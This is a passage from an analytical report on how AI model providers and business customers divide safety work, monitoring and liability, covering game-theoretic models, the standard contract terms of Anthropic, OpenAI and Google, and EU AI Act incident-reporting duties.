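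Without a rule, the earlier figures apply and the product's safety is 0.50. Suppose the regulator now requires the bank to deliver at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds, and requires nothing of the provider. The provider can then stop investing altogether. The bank has to raise safety from zero to 0.49 by itself, which costs it 0.240. Its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays. The provider earns 0.245 without investing, compared with 0.1875 before, and safety falls to 0.49.

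The move works only because the rule lets the provider rely on the bank to close the gap. Without the rule, the bank would add its usual 0.25 and stop, leaving the provider with only 0.125.

The drop in safety can be much larger than 0.01. With an equal split, the provider gains by cutting its investment to zero whenever the required level is above 0.375, because half of that level then exceeds 0.1875. A minimum of 0.38 would therefore reduce safety from 0.50 to 0.38. The table compares some rules under an equal split.

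| Rule | Provider's investment | Bank's investment | Final safety | Provider's profit | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Bank must deliver 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.213 |
| Provider must reach 0.50 and bank 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Letting the companies renegotiate does not solve the problem. If they choose a new split to maximize their total profit after the regulator announces the 0.49 rule, the provider's share rises to about 88%. The provider then does half the work, but safety is still 0.49 and the bank earns nothing.

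Laufer and colleagues prove that with quadratic costs, there is always some minimum just below the unregulated safety level that backfires if it applies only to the specialist and both companies get some of the revenue. Their revised version of June 2025 extends the proof to products whose performance matters as well as their safety. Some minimum still backfires if both companies would have invested in safety and performance without a rule, and if improving one does not make improving the other too expensive. The market must already reward safety to some extent, because otherwise there would be no investment in safety for a weak rule to reduce.

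A minimum for the provider alone does not backfire in this game. A minimum for the finished product cannot backfire either if it is at least as high as the unregulated level, but one that is too high drives both companies out. Even a minimum that keeps both companies in can eliminate the bank's profit. If the bank must deliver 0.6, for example, the provider invests only about 0.05, just enough to keep the bank from leaving, and the bank earns nothing.

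Setting minimums for both companies can raise safety and both companies' profits. This happens if the minimums make each company do slightly more than it otherwise would, provided that safety and performance do not affect each other's costs too strongly. Without the rule, each company would like the other to do more but cannot trust a promise to do so. The rule makes both promises credible. In the example, total profit is highest when the minimums are twice the unregulated levels, as in the last row of the table. A single owner would choose the same levels. Safety can still fall when the rule covers both companies. With minimums of 0.1 for the provider and 0.45 for the product, the provider invests 0.1 and safety falls to 0.45.

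A contract could set the same two minimums without a regulator. Laufer and colleagues suggest this, since their rules achieve what a simple revenue split cannot. But this works only for duties that both sides can check, such as keeping logs or answering an alert within a day. A contract that makes the bank alone responsible for safe use could have the same effect as the weak rule if the provider counts on the bank to make up for whatever the provider leaves undone.

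### Customers that compete with each other

Laufer and colleagues leave open what happens when specialists compete. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models one provider and several rival firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Accidents cost only the firms money, but the provider still has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

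In this game, each firm has a target level of safety and makes up any shortfall left by the provider's work. Competition pushes the target above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents can take business from its rivals. The provider, however, may invest too little, because it pays the whole cost of its safety work but receives only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates.

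Suppose there are 20 firms, the provider gets half of each firm's gain, each safety example costs everyone the same, and *n* of the provider's general examples are worth only √*n* of a firm's own. With a fixed subscription fee, the provider collects 25 examples according to Tsoy's formulas, although 100 would be best for the industry. If the firms' safety target is high enough, they make up the difference and safety does not suffer, but together they have to collect 100 more examples to replace the 75 the provider did not collect. The firms would be willing to pay the provider to collect more, but none does because each negotiates separately.

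This favorable result does not extend to monitoring for misuse. A bank can collect more test cases for its own agent, but if the provider stops comparing traffic across customers, the bank cannot make up for the loss.

How much the provider gains from each improvement also depends on the type of fee. A volume fee raises the firm's cost per sale, so the firm loses business to its rivals and some of the value is lost before it reaches the provider. With ten firms selling moderately similar products, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider gains about 19% less from each improvement under a volume fee than under a subscription. A minimum-spending commitment works much like a subscription until the customer reaches the minimum. A long contract may therefore give the provider a somewhat stronger reason to invest, as long as it doesn't also make the provider complacent about losing the customer.

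Tsoy finds that setting a minimum does not backfire. A minimum below the firms' own target changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces anyone's investment, although a very strict one may drive the provider out or make firms give up on AI. Laufer and colleagues reach a different result, which Tsoy attributes to their quadratic costs and simpler treatment of competition and bargaining.

The order of moves probably also matters. In the game where a weak rule backfires, the companies settle the split before the provider invests, so the provider keeps its share even if the bank has to do all the work. Tsoy's firms negotiate the fee after seeing the model, and they can deduct the cost of finishing the job. A five-year contract at fixed prices is more like the first case, and one whose price can be renegotiated after each new model is more like the second. If so, a weak rule on customers is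 most likely to backfire under long fixed-price contracts.

These games are more useful for predicting who will do safety work than whether a company will keep its word. Each company invests once, the others see how much, and the game ends, so no company in the models can hide an incident or lose the next year's business. Harm to outsiders counts only if it affects revenue or costs. Tsoy's main measure of welfare omits the direct harm of accidents to consumers, and Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks. Both papers' results come from theory and calculation, and neither paper tests them on actual contracts.

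### One monitoring system, many threats to leave

The condition for keeping a safety promise fills part of this gap. In the single-customer example, a 5% chance of losing business worth 90 gave the provider an expected loss of 4.5 if it stopped monitoring. Now suppose it runs one system of filters and reviewers for all its customers, at a cost *C* of 60 per period. With *N* identical customers, and the other symbols as before, monitoring pays if

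*N* × *qβv*/(1 − *β*) ≥ *C*.

Since 60/4.5 is about 13.3, at least 14 customers must be able to learn of a lapse and react to it. They need not all discover it. Each has only a 5% chance of discovering it, but even one departure would cost the provider 90, and the provider has to weigh all 14 risks together before deciding to cut corners.

Having many customers thus makes an expensive promise affordable. No single bank in the example could give the provider reason to spend 60, but with 1,000 such customers, it is enough if 1.4% of them would react. This applies only to work that serves many customers at once. If the provider assigns an analyst to read one bank's alerts, that bank's business alone has to justify the expense.

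Customers pose a threat to the supplier only if they care about the lapse, so even a thousand customers pose none if they would all be indifferent to a fraud against another business's customers.

### When customers compare notes

So far, each customer has acted only on what it discovers itself. If a customer that finds a lapse tells the others and they all leave, the provider's expected loss grows much faster with the number of customers. The chance that at least one of *N* customers discovers the lapse is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*, and the provider then loses 90 from each of the *N* customers.

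| Customers | Expected loss if each keeps its discovery to itself | Expected loss if they share discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 38.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 66.8 |
| 10 | 45 | 361 |
| 14 | 63 | 646 |

The provider needs only four customers to make spending 60 on monitoring worthwhile if they tell each other about incidents, but 14 if they don't. A confidentiality clause that stops customers from discussing incidents can therefore lead the provider to break a promise it would otherwise keep, even if nobody wrote the clause for that purpose.

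The calculation assumes that customers discover lapses independently. Sharing reports adds nothing if all customers would notice the same symptom on the same day, and it helps most when each sees different evidence, for example when one bank catches a strange refund and another a late warning. The calculation also assumes that other customers believe the report and can leave, but lock-in periods may prevent them from leaving.

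If customers share warnings with each other, the provider has a reason to pay them to keep quiet. With ten customers, a bank that speaks out costs the provider the bank's own 90 in business plus 810 from the other nine. Even a generous discount for keeping quiet would cost the provider less. The bank may well accept, since a warning mostly benefits the other customers, some of whom are its competitors.

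### Shared faults and small customers

A provider that sees many customers' traffic also has more chances to catch an attack. If the gang in the earlier example splits a fraud across forty businesses, and each fragment has a 2% chance of looking suspicious, the chance that at least one does is 55%. Once one does, the provider can search the other accounts for the same pattern and block it everywhere. A customer whose traffic the provider cannot see may still benefit from a better filter, but does not contribute to the search.

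Serving many customers also makes faults worse, because an update that causes one bank's agent to ignore its refund limit may do the same at every business with a similar tool. Suppose a fault would cost each customer 10, and checking an update costs 60 and lowers the chance of the fault by one percentage point. The check saves each customer 0.1 on average, so it is worthwhile with more than 600 customers. But if the provider can recover only half of this benefit through its fees, it gains from the check only with more than 1,200 customers. With 900 customers, it would skip a check that is worth its cost.

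A provider has a strong reason to avoid a fault that everybody would notice, because many customers could leave at once. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a fault could do far more harm than that, the provider has too little reason to prevent it, even if every customer would leave.

Small customers contribute little to any of these threats. A shop that brings the provider a margin of 0.1 per period instead of 10 poses an expected loss of only 0.045, and the provider would need 1,334 such shops to justify the shared system. Small customers are also likely to get the standard terms, because negotiating with each would cost the provider more than its business is worth.

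The shops may still be protected. If fourteen large banks make the provider maintain its filters, the shops benefit from the same filters at no extra cost. The protection is weaker for services the provider can supply separately, such as answering incident reports or checking for frauds that target shops but not banks. It also depends on the banks' willingness to keep monitoring the provider. An audit that costs 6 and is worth 1 to each of fourteen banks has a total value of 14, but no bank would buy it alone. The banks could share the cost if they negotiated jointly.

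## What the providers' standard contracts say

A business customer that does not negotiate gets the provider's standard terms. The standard terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give the provider broad powers to act against a customer that misuses a model, but give the customer much less help if the model goes wrong.

All three companies revise their terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain the same reporting duties and notice periods as the August 2025 version that applies on Bedrock. The OpenAI clauses in the table come from the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement. The current version replaced it on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms. The passages ConductAtlas quotes from the current version, such as those on service changes and indirect damages, have the same wording as the May 2025 version.

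Most of the Google clauses come from a 2025 version of the terms. The current version dates from October 12, 2026, and the machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* describes the same basic rules on suspension, prompt logging and discontinued services.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using customers' traffic to prevent abuse | No separate clause | Allowed | May log prompts to check for violations |
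| What the customer must report | Compromised account, some attacks | Unauthorized access | Unauthorized use or access |
| Questions about the customer's use | Customer must answer reasonable ones | No clause | Google may inspect applications and data |
| Notice of changes to the service | No clause | If an update materially reduces functionality | 12 months before ending a service, with exceptions |
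| Notice of new contract terms | 30 days | 30 days if OpenAI judges the change material | 30 days if material |
| Suspension for a policy violation | On reasonable belief | Yes | After 24 hours, or at once in some cases |
| Leaving without giving a reason | Customer at any time, Anthropic with 30 days' notice | No general right for either side | Customer at any time, subject to commitments; Google with 30 days' notice |
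| Warranty on the service | None | It will match its documentation | None |
| Lawsuits the provider covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees, both sides | 12 months' fees, both sides | Limits the amount |

### What each side must report

Stolen credentials are the only one of the four kinds of trouble that the bank clearly must report under all three contracts. If the bank finds out that a stranger has used its access key, it must promptly tell the provider. Google Cloud also requires the bank to make commercially reasonable efforts to stop the unauthorized use. Anthropic also requires the bank to report denial-of-service attacks on the account, in which an attacker floods a service with requests.

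If a bank's agent refunds $500 when its limit is $50, the bank doesn't have to tell Anthropic or OpenAI, because nobody has broken into the account. It doesn't have to report a slow decline in the agent's work either. An employee who uses the model to write fraudulent letters breaks the provider's usage policy, and the bank is responsible for the account, but neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's terms expressly require the bank to report the employee. Google's reporting clause covers any unauthorized use of the service, which might include the letters.

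Anthropic may ask a customer questions, including to verify who the customer is, and is entitled to reasonable answers. This right matters most on Bedrock, where Anthropic does not see prompts. OpenAI's agreement has no comparable clause. Google may instead investigate a possible violation itself, including by looking at the customer's applications and data.

The providers' duties to inform their customers are much weaker. Neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's agreement requires the provider to tell customers if a model has started to behave badly, if another customer has had an accident with it, or if attackers have found a way around its safeguards. OpenAI must email the customer if an update materially reduces what the service can do. But OpenAI could argue that this clause does not apply to a model that has become easier to talk into oversized refunds, because the model can still do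 everything it did before.

Reporting can also harm the bank. Google may suspend an account at once if it suspects that an outsider has gained access, which is what a bank reports when it loses a key. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes there is a risk to its services, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses from a suspension. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to treat a customer more leniently for reporting an incident. In the earlier calculation, the bank reported an incident only when its losses from reporting were small enough, and the standard terms do little to reduce those losses.

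Customers can also warn each other, which would greatly strengthen the pressure on a provider to monitor. OpenAI's agreement makes this harder by barring either side from making "any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" without written permission. A bank that announced that its OpenAI-based agent had paid wrong refunds might break this clause. The clause does not stop the bank from warning another bank privately, provided it reveals nothing confidential. Anthropic's terms contain no such ban. They treat prompts and answers as the customer's confidential information, so the bank may share its logs of a failure, but not what Anthropic has told it in confidence.

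### Permission to look for abuse

OpenAI's contract gives it the clearest permission to monitor. It may use customers' content as necessary to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. ConductAtlas found the same wording in a 2026 version. OpenAI may keep abusive content after the contract ends. After suspending or terminating a customer's access, it may also share information about that content if reasonably necessary to protect others. If it caught a gang using one bank's stolen key, this clause could let it warn the other thirty-nine businesses.

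Anthropic may use a customer's confidential information only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract. This probably covers checking for violations of the usage policy, since Anthropic can suspend customers that break it, but the main terms are less explicit about this than OpenAI's. Anthropic may share this information only with employees, agents and advisers who need it, unless the law requires wider disclosure. It could presumably still warn other customers about an attack in general terms.

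Google added its clause on October 17, 2024. If its automated tools detect possible abuse, Google may log the prompts solely to determine whether a violation occurred. According to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, this logging applies only to customers on the online terms who do not have an invoiced account, and they may request an exemption. The logging would therefore probably not cover a large bank that pays by invoice. That suits the bank's duty of confidentiality, but Google keeps less evidence about some of its highest-traffic customers as a result.

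These clauses allow the provider to look for abuse but do not require it to do so well. OpenAI's agreement and Anthropic's terms set no minimum number of reviewers, no deadline for reading an alert and no required rate of detection. The provider could halve its monitoring team without breaking any clause the bank could cite. The standard terms thus leave diligent monitoring to the ongoing relationship between provider and customer, as the theory of incomplete contracts would suggest. More surprisingly, they also omit some duties that a court could easily check, such as notifying customers of a known fault within a set number of days.

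OpenAI offers customers one form of outside evidence, the latest reports of independent audits of its security policies, procedures and controls. A customer may request them in writing at most once a year. The reports could help the bank judge how well OpenAI protects its data, but they won't necessarily show whether OpenAI catches fraud or tests its updates. They are confidential, so the bank may not share them with other customers. Anthropic's main terms contain no right to an audit report.

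### Changes to the model and to the contract

Customers have little time to react to a bad update. If OpenAI gives notice that an update materially reduces functionality, the customer has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' notice if it does. A bank with 50,000 conversations a day would see 250,000 in those five days, enough to catch most common faults. A shop with 20 a day would see only 100, and even if none of them showed a fault, that could not rule out a failure rate of just under 3%.

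The deadline is even harder to meet for security changes. A customer may leave if an OpenAI update materially weakens the security of the service as a whole, but only within five business days of the update, and the clause does not require OpenAI to announce it. In the version of the agreement that a US government purchasing agency approved in April 2026, the five days begin when the customer becomes aware of the update.

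Google Cloud promises more, giving 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service or an important function, or makes a significant change to an interface that would break customers' software. But it need not give notice if it offers a materially similar replacement. A newer model might well count as one, so the bank could lose the version it tested without the 12 months' warning. Google may also act sooner to comply with the law, address a material security risk or avoid a substantial economic burden. The security exception is useful because it lets Google withdraw a dangerous model without waiting a year, but the economic exception is harder to defend on safety grounds.

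Anthropic's main terms require it to give 30 days' notice of new terms and prices, but they don't require any notice before it changes or withdraws a model.

The contract may also change many times during a long relationship. From January to July 2026, Google Cloud recorded changes to its main platform terms on four dates and to its service-specific terms on eleven. Most were minor, such as new product names. Some later changes added to the customer's responsibilities. According to ConductAtlas, in October 2026 Google extended its use restrictions to AI agents and made customers cover claims from breaches involving those agents.

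OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, similarly make customers responsible for what its agentic features do on their behalf. Customers must give clear instructions, set suitable limits, and review the agents' actions. This is sensible, because only the bank knows what its agent may refund. However, the section on agents doesn't require OpenAI to tell customers when its agents have been exceeding their limits elsewhere.

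A long contract can delay such changes. With some exceptions, OpenAI's updates do not apply to order forms that both sides signed before OpenAI gave notice. This protects a bank with a three-year order form from unexpected changes, but it could also keep the bank on the old usage rules until renewal, even if experience has shown that they need tightening. New rules still apply if the law requires them, or when the bank starts using a new service that they cover. The delay may therefore be short for a customer that keeps adopting new services and features, since these appear often.

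### Suspension

Providers have the most freedom when they need to suspend a customer quickly. Anthropic may suspend all or part of a customer's access if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users has broken the usage policy. It need only make reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore access as soon as reasonably possible once the problem is fixed. Even if the customer is not at fault, Anthropic may suspend service if serving the customer would materially raise its costs or if one of its own suppliers cuts it off.

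OpenAI has a more gradual procedure for individual users. It may first ask the customer to suspend a user who breaks the rules, and it suspends the user itself if the customer does not act promptly. This lets the bank question the employee while its other staff keep working. OpenAI may still suspend the whole customer for breaking its policies, or in a "security emergency", which includes any use that could reasonably create a credible risk of harm. In an emergency, it must make reasonable efforts to keep the suspension narrow. The US government's version drops policy violations as a ground for suspension, so a powerful customer can change this term.

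Google Cloud appears to give customers the most time. If a customer violates Google's acceptable use policy, Google asks the customer to correct the violation and may suspend service if the customer does not do so within 24 hours. But another clause lets Google immediately suspend a customer that breaches the contract's use restrictions, which include a ban on violating the acceptable use policy. Google therefore seems able to suspend service without waiting 24 hours.

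Google widened its powers again in September 2026, when it expanded the grounds for suspension and for billing a full month's usage, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* (2026). These grounds now include "Customer Malfeasance", which covers bad-faith dealing, dishonesty and attempts to avoid fees or get around usage limits. The change seems aimed more at protecting Google's income than at safety.

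### Leaving, and how long contracts last

Some providers let the bank leave much more easily than others. Under Anthropic's terms, the bank can leave at any time, but Anthropic can also end the contract on 30 days' notice, however much the bank has invested in its agent. Google can also end a contract with a customer of its main cloud platform on 30 days' notice, although it gives a year's notice before discontinuing a service for everyone.

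OpenAI's agreement is closer to the fixed-term contract in the economic models. Either side may end it early if the other becomes insolvent or fails to fix a material breach within 30 days. Otherwise, both are generally bound for the term in the order form. This protects the bank from losing its supplier on short notice. But if the contract ends early, any unpaid minimum commitment is due immediately unless the customer ended it for cause.

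Suppose the bank commits $6 million over three years, and after paying $2 million it discovers that OpenAI has stopped checking for misuse. Leaving would cost it the remaining $4 million unless it could show a material breach, which would be hard because OpenAI never promised to check. It is also unclear whether a customer that uses the special right to leave after a damaging update still owes its minimum, because the agreement does not define "for cause".

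A contract's length appears only in its order form, and few order forms are public. ServiceNow, which sells software for running businesses, signed a three-year contract with OpenAI in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that ServiceNow also committed to a certain amount of revenue. The value of the deal depends on how many of ServiceNow's customers use OpenAI's models. ServiceNow is building the models into products for other businesses, so its contract may differ from a typical bank's.

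OpenAI's order forms can also renew automatically. If the customer renews without signing a new form, the next term is as long as the last. A customer that wants to leave or buy less must give notice at least 30 days before the renewal. A bank on a three-year term that misses this deadline could be bound for three more years, so it should review its provider's safety record well before the deadline.

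### Who pays when something goes wrong

Suppose the bank pays its provider $2 million a year under a five-year contract, and a faulty update costs the bank $10 million in mistaken refunds. Anthropic and OpenAI both limit their total liability to the fees of the previous 12 months, so the bank could recover at most $2 million, however long the contract runs. If the fault appeared after one month, the limit would be the roughly $167,000 the bank had paid by then.

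The bank would first have to show that the provider owed it anything. Anthropic provides its service "as is" and does not promise that the model's answers are accurate. OpenAI promises that the service will match its documentation in all material respects, but does not promise to correct defects. The customer must judge for itself whether the answers suit its purpose. Both companies generally exclude liability for lost profits and other indirect losses. OpenAI makes exceptions, for example if it breaks its security commitments, and it lifts the cap on its liability for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

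The caps apply equally to both sides, but the largest exceptions, which are for indemnities, favor the providers. An indemnity is a promise to defend the other side against outsiders' lawsuits and pay the resulting damages. The providers' indemnities cover claims that the service or, in many cases, its output infringes someone's intellectual property. Customers' indemnities cover much more. OpenAI's customers, for example, must cover any claim related to the applications they build. If an account holder sued OpenAI because the bank's agent gave a false answer about fees, the bank would have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and damages, without a cap.

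Indemnities can also weaken the incentive to monitor that liability gives a provider. In the earlier example, the threat of a lawsuit by the defrauded pensioners was just enough to keep the provider monitoring. But the fraudulent letters broke the usage policy, so under Anthropic's terms the bank would have to cover the pensioners' claim. If the bank could pay in full, the provider's expected cost would fall to zero.

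The indemnity in Anthropic's terms excludes claims to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of contract. Careless monitoring by Anthropic would not breach the terms, although the bank might argue that it violated the law. The indemnity gives the bank a strong reason to supervise its employees, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to compare traffic across banks.

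OpenAI's intellectual property indemnity gives customers a better incentive. OpenAI says customers lose protection for infringing output if they disabled, ignored or did not use the relevant filters and safety features. A similar condition could reward customers for keeping logs or reporting accidents, but OpenAI applies this kind of condition only to intellectual property.

### The case for these terms and the complaints against them

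Providers have good reasons for much of this. A customer that pays $20,000 a year may make the model available to a million people, for a purpose the provider doesn't know about. If the provider had to cover every resulting loss, it would have to charge careful customers for the risks of careless ones, or investigate each customer before selling to it. Even with the caps, the provider could owe a full year's revenue if one bad update harmed every customer badly enough. Anthropic's terms describe the limits on liability as "an essential basis of the bargain".

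Fast suspension is also easy to defend, because a day's notice would give someone using a stolen key to write malware another day to do it. A general duty to report faults would be hard to draft, since every model makes mistakes and customers would ignore a provider that reported them all. A detailed warning about a new attack could also teach it to criminals. These two problems justify limiting the duty to serious faults and leaving dangerous details out of the reports, but they do not justify having no duty at all.

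Customers can fairly object that the terms make them responsible for problems that only the provider can detect or fix. OpenAI's agreement, for example, makes the customer "solely responsible" for all use of the model's output. This lets the provider rely on the customer, much as it does in the game where a weak safety rule backfires. The comparison is loose because the standard terms set no minimum level of safety.

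*AI Vendor Contracts Claim Broad Data Rights in 92%* (Blake, 2026) describes a March 2025 study by TermScout, a contract analysis company, which found that 92% of AI vendors' contracts claimed rights to use customers' data beyond what the service required. Blake warns that a vendor that trains a model on confidential information cannot reliably remove that information afterwards. Blake also reports that many contracts cap the vendor's liability and offer no protection against intellectual property claims, and recommends that customers negotiate a right to audit how vendors use their data.

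The 92% figure is hard to interpret because Blake does not report how many contracts TermScout examined, how it chose them or how it decided what a service required. The main complaint also does not fit the largest providers well. Anthropic's terms forbid it from training models on business customers' content, and OpenAI may use that content to improve its services only if the customer explicitly agrees.

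The definition matters for safety as well as privacy. A provider can answer the bank's prompts without checking them for fraud, so a strict reader could count OpenAI's permission to prevent abuse among the excessive rights. A customer that allowed its data to be used only to deliver the service would stop the provider from training on its conversations, but might also stop it from noticing a stolen key.

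## What the law requires providers and deployers to tell each other

The standard terms let both sides keep quiet about most accidents. Laws, mainly in Europe, limit this, but many of the reports they require go to public authorities. If Anthropic reports a dangerous fault to a regulator, the bank may not find out unless its contract entitles it to a warning.

The EU's AI Act is strictest about what it calls high-risk systems, such as software that assesses people's creditworthiness or sifts job applications. The bank's customer-service agent is probably not one, since it makes no such decisions. But the bank might also use software that scores loan applicants, which a software firm built on Claude and sells under its own name. The Act would treat the software firm as the provider of the loan software, Anthropic as the provider of the model, and the bank as the deployer. The main duty to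 report accidents with the loan software would therefore fall on the software firm, which neither trained the model nor makes the loans.

Many of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for uses such as credit scoring now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from August 2, 2028.

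The table shows which duties companies owe each other and which they owe the state. It includes DORA (the EU's law on financial firms' technology) and SB 53 (a California law on advanced AI). The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

| Duty | To the other company | To the state | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation (AI Act, Article 53) | Anthropic to companies that build on Claude | On request | August 2, 2025 |
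| Serious incidents with the most advanced models (Article 55) | None | Anthropic to the AI Office | August 2, 2025 |
| Suppliers' information and help (Article 25) | Anthropic to the software firm | None | December 2, 2027 |
| Risks and incidents in use (Article 26) | Bank to the software firm | Bank to the national authority | December 2, 2027 |
| Serious incidents with high-risk systems (Article 73) | None | Software firm to the national authority | August 2, 2026 on paper |
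| Required contract terms (DORA, Article 30) | Technology supplier to the bank | Supplier cooperates with the bank's supervisors | January 17, 2025 |
| Critical safety incidents (SB 53) | None | AI developer to California | January 1, 2026 |

The article on incident reports applies from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The Omnibus kept that date but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the article probably has little effect on the loan software before December 2027.

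Loan software already on the market by then is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. This gives the software firm a reason to put off major changes, including some that would make the product safer.

### What suppliers must tell the companies that build on their models

The software firm has to document its product, assess its risks and correct its faults, and it cannot do this well without knowing how Claude behaves. Paragraph 4 of the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, therefore requires the firm and Anthropic to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the firm needs to comply fully with the Act. The firm may have only 15 days to report a serious incident, so an agreement that gave Anthropic a month to answer technical questions would probably not meet this requirement.

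The Omnibus added AI models by name to the supplies this rule covers and made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the article does not require any particular contract clauses, such as notice of updates. It covers only help from the supplier to the firm, so the firm does not have to tell Anthropic under this article when the loan software fails.

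The firm may need several such agreements. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles defined in the Act. If the firm buys Claude through Bedrock, AWS can see some of the traffic and Anthropic knows how it trained the model, so the firm could need help from both to investigate an accident properly.

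A bank can also become the provider of a high-risk system if it uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose or creates an agent for one, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). This could easily happen during a long contract. For example, if the bank let its customer-service agent decide who gets an overdraft in the third year, it would have to manage the agent's risks, document it in detail and register it in an EU database. It didn't have to do any of this when the agent only answered questions about fees.

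If the bank repurposes a finished AI system in this way, Article 25(2) requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, tell the bank about known limitations and failure modes, and give it access for testing. This comes close to the warning that the standard terms lack. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a single sentence in the standard terms might be enough to do that. Article 25(4) has no such exception, so a company that supplies only the model for a high-risk system still needs a written agreement.

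### What model providers must disclose

Article 53 applies whether or not the use is high-risk, so it also helps the bank with its customer-service agent. It requires providers of general-purpose models to make technical documentation available to downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on those models, as the European Commission explains. The bank is probably a downstream provider, because it had its agent built and runs it under its own name. The documentation should help the bank understand what Claude can and cannot do. But even if Anthropic keeps it up to date, it is a poor substitute for an urgent warning about a new way to trick the agent.

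If the provider does not supply the documentation, the bank can complain to the European Commission under Article 89(2). The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks for a reasoned complaint, with supporting documents where possible. The bank must identify itself, but the Commission treats complaints as confidential. A complaint is especially useful during a lock-in period because the bank can put pressure on its provider without ending the contract.

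Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most advanced models, which pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must evaluate the models, reduce their risks and protect them against cyberattacks. They must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay" (as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). The European Commission says it has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, and that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice that explains how to comply.

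The Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed limits for the first report. Providers have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The Commission does not consider a report an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

None of this requires the provider to warn its customers. If a gang found a way to make Claude approve false refunds at forty banks, Anthropic might have to tell the AI Office, but Article 55 would not require it to warn other banks that use Claude.

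### One incident, step by step

Suppose that in March 2028, the bank's staff discover that the loan software has given lower scores to applicants with foreign-sounding names since an update to the model. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination belongs to the last group, while a mistaken refund of $500 would not qualify as a serious incident.

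The steps below follow the European Commission's *Article 26* for the bank and its *Article 73* for the software firm and the authority.

| Who acts | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Tell the software firm first, then any importer or distributor and the national authority | Immediately after identifying the incident |
| Bank | Stop using the software if following its instructions may create a risk | No fixed number of days |
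| Software firm | Get technical help from Anthropic | Whatever their agreement provides |
| Software firm | Report to the national authority | Once a link to the software is reasonably likely, and within 15 days of awareness |
| Anthropic | Report to the AI Office, if this also counts as a serious incident with its model | 15 days under the Code |
| National authority | Take appropriate measures | Within seven days of the software firm's report |
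| Anyone | Warn other banks that use the same model | No such duty |

The software firm would have only ten days to report if someone dies, and only two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. If banks in four countries use the same biased software, the two-day limit may well apply. The firm can meet that limit with an incomplete report and send the rest later.

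The Act is less clear about when the 15 days begin. Under its text, they start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. On one reading, the firm could lose a week because the bank was slow to call. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the Commission's draft guidance starts the 15 days when the provider itself becomes aware. This is fairer to the firm but lets a slow bank delay the report. The Act required the guidance by August 2, 2025, but the Commission only issued the draft on September 26 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

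A longer delay could come before anyone knows there is an incident. The bank must report immediately, but only once it has identified one. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems, but financial institutions meet this duty if they follow existing financial rules on internal governance. Those rules may not make the bank compare scores across groups of applicants, so it could take six months to notice the bias without necessarily missing a deadline.

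The bank's duty to tell the authority as well as the software firm also discourages the two companies from colluding. In the earlier model of repeated dealings, two companies could profit from hiding each other's failures. For serious incidents with high-risk systems, the bank would now have to break the law to keep such an agreement. If the bank reported the incident as required, the authority would learn of it even if the software firm kept quiet.

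After reporting, the firm must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the software in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But Anthropic controls the model and could update or withdraw the version that produced the biased scores, and Article 73 does not address suppliers. The firm would need a contract that keeps that version available for the investigation.

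It would also need evidence. The bank must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, or as financial law requires. On Bedrock, AWS keeps traffic for at most 30 days, so after that the bank may hold the only copy.

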